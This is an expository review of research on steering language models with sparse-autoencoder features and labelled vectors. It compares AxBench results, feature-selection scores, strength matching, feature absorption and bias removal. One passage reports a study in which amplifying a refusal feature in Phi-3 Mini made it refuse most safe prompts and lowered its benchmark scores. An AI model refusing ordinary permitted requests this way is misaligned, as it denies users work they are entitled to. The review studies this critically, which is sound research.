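To test a steering method, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated answers at 14 strengths. As in the Eiffel Tower test, a language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (C), instruction-following (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

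$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. AxBench used five of the ten instructions to choose the best strength for the concept and the other five to calculate the reported score.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and this prompt went before the instruction. The benchmark also included three kinds of fine-tuning on the 72 positive examples. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights, LoRA trained small extra matrices alongside them, and LoReFT trained a small edit to the activations.

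Wu and colleagues also introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction **w** by gradient descent. During training, it computes max(0, **h** · **w**) for the activation **h** at each token, averages the k largest values, and adds **w** multiplied by that average to the activations. Training adjusts **w** until the steered model assigns high probability to responses that contain the concept. The direction therefore has to both detect the concept and make the model express it, whereas a difference-in-means vector is computed without feedback from the model's output.

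| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
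| Feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that more than four in five answers steered by a feature scored zero on at least one criterion. For difference in means, the standard labelled vector, it was at least three in four. Difference in means did better than the feature, but both were poor, and the gap between them is small compared with the gap to prompting. Difference in means beat the feature on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. Four other vectors built from the concept examples scored below the features. Prompting did much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the features and difference-in-means vectors hardly improved.

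A direction that is good at detecting a concept evidently isn't always good at producing it. Wu and colleagues tested detection separately, measuring the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than a passage without it. Difference in means reached 0.942 and the features only 0.695. Using the labelled examples to pick the best-detecting feature for each concept raised detection to 0.917, but steering dropped slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained to separate the two sets of examples, detected concepts about as well as difference in means (0.940) but steered worse than the features (0.098).

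Wu and colleagues conceded that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name particular words and miss abstract themes, and that this partly explains the features' low scores. Researchers who replied to AxBench mostly focused on this point, arguing that the benchmark had tested badly chosen features.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that mainly respond to patterns in the input from features that mainly affect the output. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on these tokens. Calculating it requires only the list and a record of which text activates the feature.

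The output score requires an experiment. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up very high, and find whichever listed token the model now ranks best as the next one. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, then

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

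A score near 1 means steering makes one of the listed tokens almost certain to come next. The test requires one extra run of the model per feature and no texts about the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82, because it activates on the word "primary" and its word list consists of spellings of "primary". Its output score is practically zero. At moderate strength it had no visible effect on a story beginning "She saw a", and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its word list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with her hair a mess. A researcher going only by the word lists would have expected both features to work.

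Among 100 random features per layer, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third. Features in between scored low on both, although the common advice is to steer in the middle layers and Anthropic's bridge feature came from one. A low output score is weak evidence that a feature can't steer, because the score only measures an immediate push towards particular words. A middle-layer feature for an abstract theme could make no listed word likely straight after "In my experience," and still shape the whole answer.

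Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped the features with low output scores. They took the figures for the other methods from Wu and colleagues.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
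| Features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right relative to the original AxBench figures. Compared with their own rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 31 came before any filtering, which they suggest may be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. They didn't rerun the labelled methods, so we can't tell from this table whether those scores would have risen too.

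Filtering out a feature also removes its concept, so the filtered averages cover only concepts with a promising feature, while the labelled methods were tested on all 500. Someone who wants to steer a particular concept can use the output score to judge whether the available feature is likely to work, but the score doesn't provide a better feature if it isn't.

### Does an interpretable dictionary steer better?

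Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, to test whether easily described features are also useful. The autoencoders covered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. Wang and colleagues measured steering with the AxBench procedure on 100 features from each autoencoder. They measured interpretability with the same kind of test as Cunningham and colleagues, in which a language model predicts a feature's activity from its description.

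The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. This coefficient is the share of pairs ranked in the same order by both measures minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 with about 50 active features) and absent in the densest.

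Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to choose features. They turn a feature up and measure how much this changes

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} \log p_j$$

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. They interpret a lower C as a more confident prediction, though the formula can give the reverse. For k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. The slip does no harm here, because they rank features by the size of the change and ignore its sign.

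On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without feature selection, 0.233 with selection by the output score and 0.328 with selection by the new measure. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but their mean scores for the three models give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Some of the improvement may also come from the selection procedure, which tries steering with several groups of features and keeps the best group for each autoencoder.

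After selection, an autoencoder's interpretability no longer predicted how much it had gained (coefficient −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant among the most effective features. But they measured each autoencoder's percentage gain over its own starting score. A more interpretable autoencoder that started with a higher score and gained the same percentage would still score higher.

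### Choosing features with labelled posts

The most direct answer to AxBench came in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) started from topics that people had labelled and looked for features that matched, rather than taking a feature's machine-written description and testing it.

The labels were the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the share of tokens in each post on which each feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then compared these predictions with the real tags, using

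$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the posts on which feature and tag agree that the topic is present, FP the posts where only the feature indicates it, and FN the posts where only the tag does. With their settings, w is about 20 for a tag found on 2% of posts, so the score strongly favours features that are seldom active outside their topic. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

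For every pair they generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, choosing the strength on some instructions and scoring it on others. On several forums the average came close to LoRA's AxBench score for this model, about 0.6. Wu and colleagues had reported less than 0.2 for features. The claim in the paper's full title, that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", holds for difference in means as AxBench scored it, but not for prompting, the simplest baseline, which still did better.

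Even the comparison with difference in means is indirect, because the concepts differ. AxBench sampled its concepts at random from a catalogue, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches among topics like baseball and dinosaurs. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, so they were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reasonably reply that easier topics wouldn't by themselves explain why features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade alone. But they didn't build difference-in-means vectors from the same tagged posts, so the experiment can't show that the dictionary added anything to the labels.

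In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that using labelled examples to pick features made steering slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result, most likely because they could drop topics that no feature matched well, while Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept. Removing the output-score filter changed Jørgensen and Hansen's results only modestly, since most features that closely tracked a human topic in running text also steered towards it. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same pipeline with a public set of autoencoders.

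In one of their examples, the model with the alcohol feature turned up was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which earned a good score of 1.5. With the China feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero. The judge also made mistakes, such as marking the concept as absent when a "Spain" feature made the model write its code comments in Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

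### Giving both methods the same examples

A fairer test uses the same examples to choose the dictionary feature and to compute the labelled vector. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this with pairs of prompts, one with an instruction such as "answer in lower case" and one without. The labelled vector was the average difference between their activations. To choose the dictionary feature, Xie listed the features most active on the last token of each prompt, removed those that were also prominent without the instruction, and used one of the remaining features as the steering vector.

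The results on Gemma 2 9B were mixed. With no instruction in the prompt, the labelled vector produced valid JSON in 97.6% of answers, compared with 43.9% for the best feature. For lower case, the labelled vector was slightly ahead, at 95.6% to 92.2%. For upper case, the feature was ahead, at 81.6% to 65.5%, and also did better than the written instruction (70.1%). Neuronpedia describes the feature used for upper case as concerning rules and conditions in user agreements. Another feature, whose description does mention JSON, never produced valid JSON.

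Xie tested the base versions of the 2B and 9B models on four sets of mathematical word problems. Steering at a constant strength made the 2B model write "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength with each generated token. The feature then did better than the labelled vector in seven of eight comparisons. On one set, the 9B model solved 70.8% of the problems with the feature and 56.0% with the labelled vector. But much of this gain came from the opening word. Appending a single word such as "Since" to the prompt worked about as well as the feature, and including eight worked examples in the prompt worked better than every kind of steering.

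A single feature may also be too little when the dictionary has split a concept across several, as it did with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they behave on two labelled sets of texts, then steer with the top hundred or more. They kept the top 50, drew another 50 at random from the next hundred, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these draws steered better than the top 100, so the ranking evidently missed useful features.

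Their remedy starts with the highest-ranked features and adds each one's neighbours, the features whose decoder directions are most similar to it, giving less weight to less similar neighbours. In Llama 2 7B, the share of successfully detoxified answers was 62.8% without steering and 67.9% with an ordinary labelled vector. Ranking features by their mean difference raised the share to 80.8%, and adding neighbours raised it to 85.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, adding neighbours to the mean-difference ranking made almost no difference (73.77% to 73.79%), though it improved another ranking method by about four points. In a third task, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, the labelled vector did as well as any set of features on Gemma.

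The method does improve steering, but it gives up the simplicity of a single named feature, and some of the features it adds are odd. The top five features for detoxification in Gemma 2 2B included one for differing perspectives and values in relationships. Neuronpedia describes that feature's nearest neighbour as concerning women's health issues in the workplace. A vector built this way to reduce toxicity could also change what the model writes about women, and neither the success rate nor the fluency score would measure that off-target effect.

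### What counts as equal strength

Every comparison so far depends on how hard each vector pushes. Giving two vectors the same length seems fair, but later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. An alternative is to scale each vector until it changes the model's predictions by the same amount. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering, p₀ and p:

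$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p(t)}$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, showed that the choice can change a result. They used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, that the model should continue with "is" or "are". For a fixed group of features, they took the difference in activations between the two sentences, decoded it and added it to the model's run on one of them to see whether the model would switch its answer. They tested both the activations that the encoder computes and activations refitted to the same dictionary by least squares. Since both versions used the same features, any disagreement came from how the activations were computed and scaled.

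On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version switched the answer 175 times. When the refitted version had the same total length, it missed 11 of those switches and made one that the encoder's version didn't. When it had the same divergence, it agreed with the encoder's version on every input. But in a test of only 24 sentences that should continue with "himself" or "herself", the two versions agreed best when they had equal length at each token.

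Zhang and colleagues compared two readings of one dictionary, not a dictionary with a labelled vector, and they say that the gender sentences do not test social bias. Matching by divergence also requires the model's output on the input being tested, so it is useful as a diagnostic but cannot set the strength in advance. Still, changing only the scaling rule produced 11 reversals, which suggests some caution about small differences between steering methods.

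AxBench avoids the problem by letting each method use whichever strength scored best. This measures the best each method can do, with some noise because the strength is chosen from 14 options using five answers. For bias, it is more useful to compare how much each method steers for the same amount of damage, which AxBench doesn't do. Conmy and Nanda's anger experiment had already made this comparison by plotting angry continuations against the loss in prediction quality.

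### Adding a concept and removing a bias

The exchange leaves little doubt that a prompt beats a single feature on the AxBench score when the goal is to make a model bring up a topic. It also shows that a feature's description alone is not enough to choose it by. It is still unclear whether a well-chosen feature beats a labelled vector built from the same examples, and results so far vary with the task. Nearly all the features that did well had also been selected by their measured effect on the output or with labelled text.

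AxBench gives an answer a high score if a concept appears where it doesn't belong. Removing a bias has the opposite aim, which is to stop a concept such as gender from affecting a decision. The answer may still mention gender, so a researcher has to compare answers across groups instead of grading each one alone.

Filtering by output score might even discard the right features. Suppose a model reads "she" in a job application and rates the applicant lower. The obvious feature to suppress is one that detects the applicant's gender in the input, but that feature may promote no particular word and so get a low output score. Turning down a feature with a high output score would more likely suppress words such as "she" in the answer and leave the rating unchanged. The test on "In my experience," can't measure the effect of removal either, because zero-ablating a feature that is inactive on those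 words changes nothing.

Completeness also matters more for removal, because gender can still affect a hiring decision through any feature that the edit leaves in place. But much of the gibberish in these experiments came from pushing features to many times their normal activation, which removal doesn't require.

Prompting's lead on AxBench also does not necessarily carry over to removing bias, because disregarding a stereotype is a harder instruction to follow than mentioning baseball. The follow-up prompt tested on BBQ made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate on questions where the text gave the answer.

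## Why a feature's label may not predict its effect

A feature's label can be roughly right about when the feature is active without predicting what steering with it will do. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the names of months, but adding its decoder direction makes the model write years. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found that the feature is active only when the month follows a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

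### What a label leaves out

A label summarises the text that activates a feature, but steering acts through what the later layers compute from the feature's direction. Steering with a small strength a changes the score of a possible next token by about a(**g** · **v**), the same gradient estimate used for attribution. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and therefore its label, but it doesn't appear in this estimate. The gradient **g** also depends on the text, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

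Even the sign of a direction or its coefficient can be wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a check on a model whose true features were known. The learned direction matched a true feature but pointed the opposite way, so trying to turn the feature on had a measured effect of exactly zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar problem with directions chosen for their large coefficients, which are estimated from data. In four sets of results, the coefficient and the measured steering effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested.

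Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders. The basic method worked. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical phrases and lists also steered the model as their labels suggested.

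Other feature labels were also inaccurate. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

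Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. This is weaker evidence against the label, since a small push in almost any direction might have switched the model from one popular sport to another. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't measure how often labels fail. Their examples show that labels need checking before anyone relies on them, and that steering can depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompt. After steering Claude 3 Sonnet with features such as "gender bias awareness", Anthropic similarly warned that a feature labelled as being about discrimination may affect text on that subject without making it predictably more or less discriminatory.

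### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with those from random directions that disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. They used small versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and looked for features that were active when the models answered open questions about themselves.

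One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". If the label described the feature's effect, adding the feature should produce more disclaimers and subtracting it should produce fewer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this with eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", collecting 12 answers to each question at each steering strength.

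| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer when the model was steered in either direction. At a strength of +500, the model instead began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But 84 of the 96 answers at that strength were heavily repetitive, and at +1000 the model mostly repeated itself.

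The original label may also have been poor. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had two language models label the feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, both described introspective self-reflection without mentioning disclaimers. That description would have predicted the contemplative answers fairly well.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Its label was also about disclaimers, as well as comparisons between AI and humans. Subtracting 200 times its direction lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, but raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as before. Turning a feature down can therefore weaken one behaviour and introduce another, which is a risk when the aim is to remove a bias.

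Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches. For 38, the words associated with the feature became steadily more or less frequent, or their frequency hardly changed. For 11, the text became incoherent. The test flagged the remaining feature as a switch, but the model's output was strings of words separated by commas.

A feature with no effect at all would have counted among the 38, so the result doesn't show that 38 of the 50 labels were correct. The test also missed the disclaimer feature, because it looked only for associated words that became rarer under steering, and this feature's words became more common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore don't estimate how often labels fail.

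### How a dictionary can divide up gender

Some mismatches between a feature's label and its effect come from how an autoencoder divides a model's activations into features. This affects any plan to remove bias by deleting a "gender" feature.

One cause is that a concept can be split across several features, as San Francisco is in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels such as "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each list. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists, so the labels were little help in distinguishing the features.

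A sparse autoencoder might split gender into separate features for pronouns, first names and job titles. If a researcher deleted only the pronoun feature, the model would still be able to recognise a woman from her name. The researcher could look for the other features by searching for similar decoder directions, but that search can miss many of them. When Chalnev and colleagues looked for features related to weddings, searching for similar directions turned up "marriage", "wife" and "husband". They found "bride and groom", "ceremony" and "in-laws" only when they compared the features' effects in steering.

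Removing a whole group of features can make a model's output incoherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model still wrote readable recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when they subtracted 500 times the direction of any one feature, but when they subtracted all three at once, it produced a recipe for "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP" with invented codes in place of ingredients and quantities.

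They found such codes in 7 of 72 answers when they suppressed all three features, and in 1 of 90 when they suppressed one feature twice as hard, which disturbed the residual stream about as much. With random directions of matching strength, they found them in 6 of 2,400 answers. In Llama, though, suppressing one feature hard enough did about as much damage as suppressing three, so part of the effect may come from the size of the edit.

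A narrower feature can also absorb part of a broader one. Suppose a model represents "woman" and "mother" by perpendicular unit vectors **u** and **w**. Every mother is a woman, so a text about a mother has the activation **u** + **w**. The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both have an activity of 1 on this text, for a total of 2.

Now let the "mother" feature's direction tilt towards **u** by an amount δ between 0 and 1, so that it points along **w** + δ**u**. The "woman" feature then needs to supply only the remaining (1 − δ)**u**. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activity becomes

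$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

Total activity falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. Training penalises activity, so it favours full absorption, where the "woman" feature does not activate on any text about a mother. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that sparsity training favours absorption whenever one feature is a special case of another.

In this example, the "woman" feature would still be active only on texts about women, so its label would look correct. But deleting it would not change how the model processes a job application that mentions maternity leave, because the "mother" feature represents the applicant's gender there. Deleting the "mother" feature as well would also remove the information that she is a parent, which some tasks need.

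### No guarantee of finding the true concepts

The dictionary might not contain a gender feature. Suppose a model reads about doctors and lawyers, each a woman or a man, and represents each person as the sum of a gender direction and a profession direction. Again, all the directions have length one and are at right angles. A dictionary of the four true concepts (woman, man, doctor, lawyer) uses two features per person, with a total activity of 2, while a dictionary of the four combinations, such as "woman doctor" and "man lawyer", uses one feature with an activity of about 1.41.

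Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training would favor the one whose features each combine a gender with a profession. Removing gender from that dictionary would require deleting all four features, which would also remove the professions. With many professions, a dictionary of combinations would need nearly twice as many features as one with separate concepts, so a limited dictionary size makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

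A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying concepts, apart from their order and scale. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. They obtain one by assuming that the texts come in pairs that differ in some concepts but not all.

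One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The colour, the texture and the descriptive adjective change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Nobody has to label what changed. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct the difference between the two activations, using as few concept changes as possible. Write **δ** for this difference, r for the encoder and q for the decoder. Training solves

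$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\boldsymbol{\delta} - q(r(\boldsymbol{\delta}))\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\boldsymbol{\delta})\|_0 \le \beta$$

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. Joshi and colleagues prove that the solution recovers a separate steering vector for each concept that varies, under certain conditions. The model must represent concepts as directions, and no more concepts may vary than the activation has dimensions. The limit β must equal the average number of concepts that really change in a pair, which nobody knows for ordinary text. In practice, they replace the count with the sum of absolute values, because a count is hard to optimise.

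The most important condition for bias is that, for any two concepts, some pairs must change one without changing the other. Gender and profession may be correlated, but if every pair that swaps a woman for a man also swaps a nurse for an engineer, the proof no longer guarantees that the method can separate them. Someone collecting pairs to study gender bias would have to know in advance that profession is likely to be confused with gender, and include male nurses and female engineers.

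Joshi and colleagues also note that a method without identifiability can give different results in different training runs. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature, and "mother" and "actress" would lower the training loss equally. The random starting values would then determine which one it learns. After absorption, the "woman" feature would not activate on mothers in one dictionary and would not activate on actresses in the other. Deleting it would leave a different part of the bias in place each time, although both features had the same label. A gender feature tested in one dictionary therefore needs retesting whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. Failing to find a gender feature in a single dictionary is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent gender.

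### The cost of amplifying refusal

A feature can also do what its label says and still damage unrelated abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and listed the fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidates to a high value and checked which increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts.

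The best feature had a large effect, but it also had large side effects. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes attempts to trick the model. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
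| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of safe prompts are unsurprising, but the losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, and on MMLU the model chose option C far more often than the others. The system prompt left both test scores almost unchanged. It caused fewer extra refusals of safe prompts than the feature did, yet worked slightly better against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It cut their average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, while the feature at its higher setting cut it to 32.6%.

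O'Brien and colleagues amplified a philosophy feature from the same dictionary to test whether refusal explained the drop in test scores. This could lower scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature, and the steered model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its MMLU score, from 68.0% to 59.1%. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever its subject. Deleting a feature doesn't require such values, but the result shows why a bias experiment should include tests unrelated to bias.

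Those tests also need to detect subtle damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that some steered answers passed a common check for broken text even though their vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. The check looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, so it missed that the model was repeating whole phrases.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Running a full set of tests on every candidate feature takes a lot of computation. Duan (2026) tried to predict which features would steer with few side effects, using statistics available before steering, in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. These statistics included how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often features are active together, and how strongly the direction affects the next-token scores.

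Duan took 300 features from each of four models and added one unit of each decoder direction at the last token of various texts. One measure, stability, was how consistently the vector changed the next-token scores. If **d**ᵢ is the change in the scores on text i and **d̄** is the average change over n texts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\, \bar{\mathbf{d}})$$

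A consistency value of 1 means that the vector pushes the output in the same direction every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends measuring this kind of consistency across contexts before relying on a feature. Duan measured side effects by counting the features in a later layer that changed by more than a set amount.

Prediction accuracy is the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on features left out of the fitting, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Duan then compared features predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy on new texts, measuring side effects relative to the size of the vector's effect on the output.

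| Model | Stability | Number of side effects | Where predicted-clean features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Side effects only, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Side effects only |

Researchers could use these correlations to narrow a long list of candidate features, but not to decide that any one feature is fit for use. In Llama, features predicted to be clean had about a quarter fewer side effects per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy (0.209 against 0.281). In Gemma, the difference was only about 4%. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so researchers would have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary.

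Duan used a small, fixed steering strength and measured side effects as changes in other features, not as wrong answers. A feature that passed this screen could still lower a test score when clamped to a high value. Screening also helps only when there are several features to choose from, and the feature through which gender affects a hiring decision may be one with many side effects.

### Choosing a vector by its measured effect

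Chalnev and colleagues propose a remedy called SAE-Targeted Steering, which chooses a steering vector by its effect on the model's output. They first measure how a vector affects every feature in the dictionary. To do this, they generate 896 short texts with the steered model, run those texts through the unsteered model, and record each feature's average activation. They then subtract the same averages for text generated without steering, which gives a list of effects **y** with one number per feature.

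Feature labels are better suited to describing the text a steered model generates than to predicting what steering with a feature's direction will do. Describing the text this way can also reveal unexpected associations. For example, steering Gemma 2 2B with a wedding feature mostly increased features for weddings and marriage, but it also increased one for female family members.

To find better vectors, Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 directions from a larger dictionary and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any steering vector **s** of length one:

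$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{M} + \mathbf{k}$$

The column **m**ⱼ of the matrix **M** is the direction in which the predicted effect on feature j grows fastest. The constant **k** covers changes that tend to occur whatever the vector. To target feature j, they use

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \frac{\mathbf{m}_j}{\|\mathbf{m}_j\|} - \frac{\mathbf{M}\mathbf{k}}{\|\mathbf{M}\mathbf{k}\|}$$

and rescale the result to length one. The subtracted term is meant to counteract the general changes.

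This formula doesn't require the other features to stay unchanged. Solving the linear formula for a vector that raises feature j and changes nothing else is the more obvious approach, but it worked much worse. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that their formula accounts for side effects indirectly. When collecting the measurements, they scaled every vector until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbed many features reached this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature was small and the fitted formula gave it little weight.

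They tested the method on nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. A language model rated the text for topic and coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score at the best strength for each topic.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature's decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
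| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Solving the linear formula directly | 0.120 | – |

For London, the score in the smaller model rose from 0.006 with the decoder direction to 0.538 with the targeted vector. But at high steering strengths, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. In the larger model, difference in means did better than the targeted vectors on four topics and about equally well on a fifth.

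Part of the gain may come from how a language model judged the text. Steering with the subtracted term alone produced text that was rated more coherent than ordinary output, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judging model may have given higher scores to text containing them.

The method can target only features that the dictionary contains. The 9B dictionary had no separate London feature, so Chalnev and colleagues had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. If a dictionary mixes gender with profession, a vector that targets one of its features will probably mix them too.

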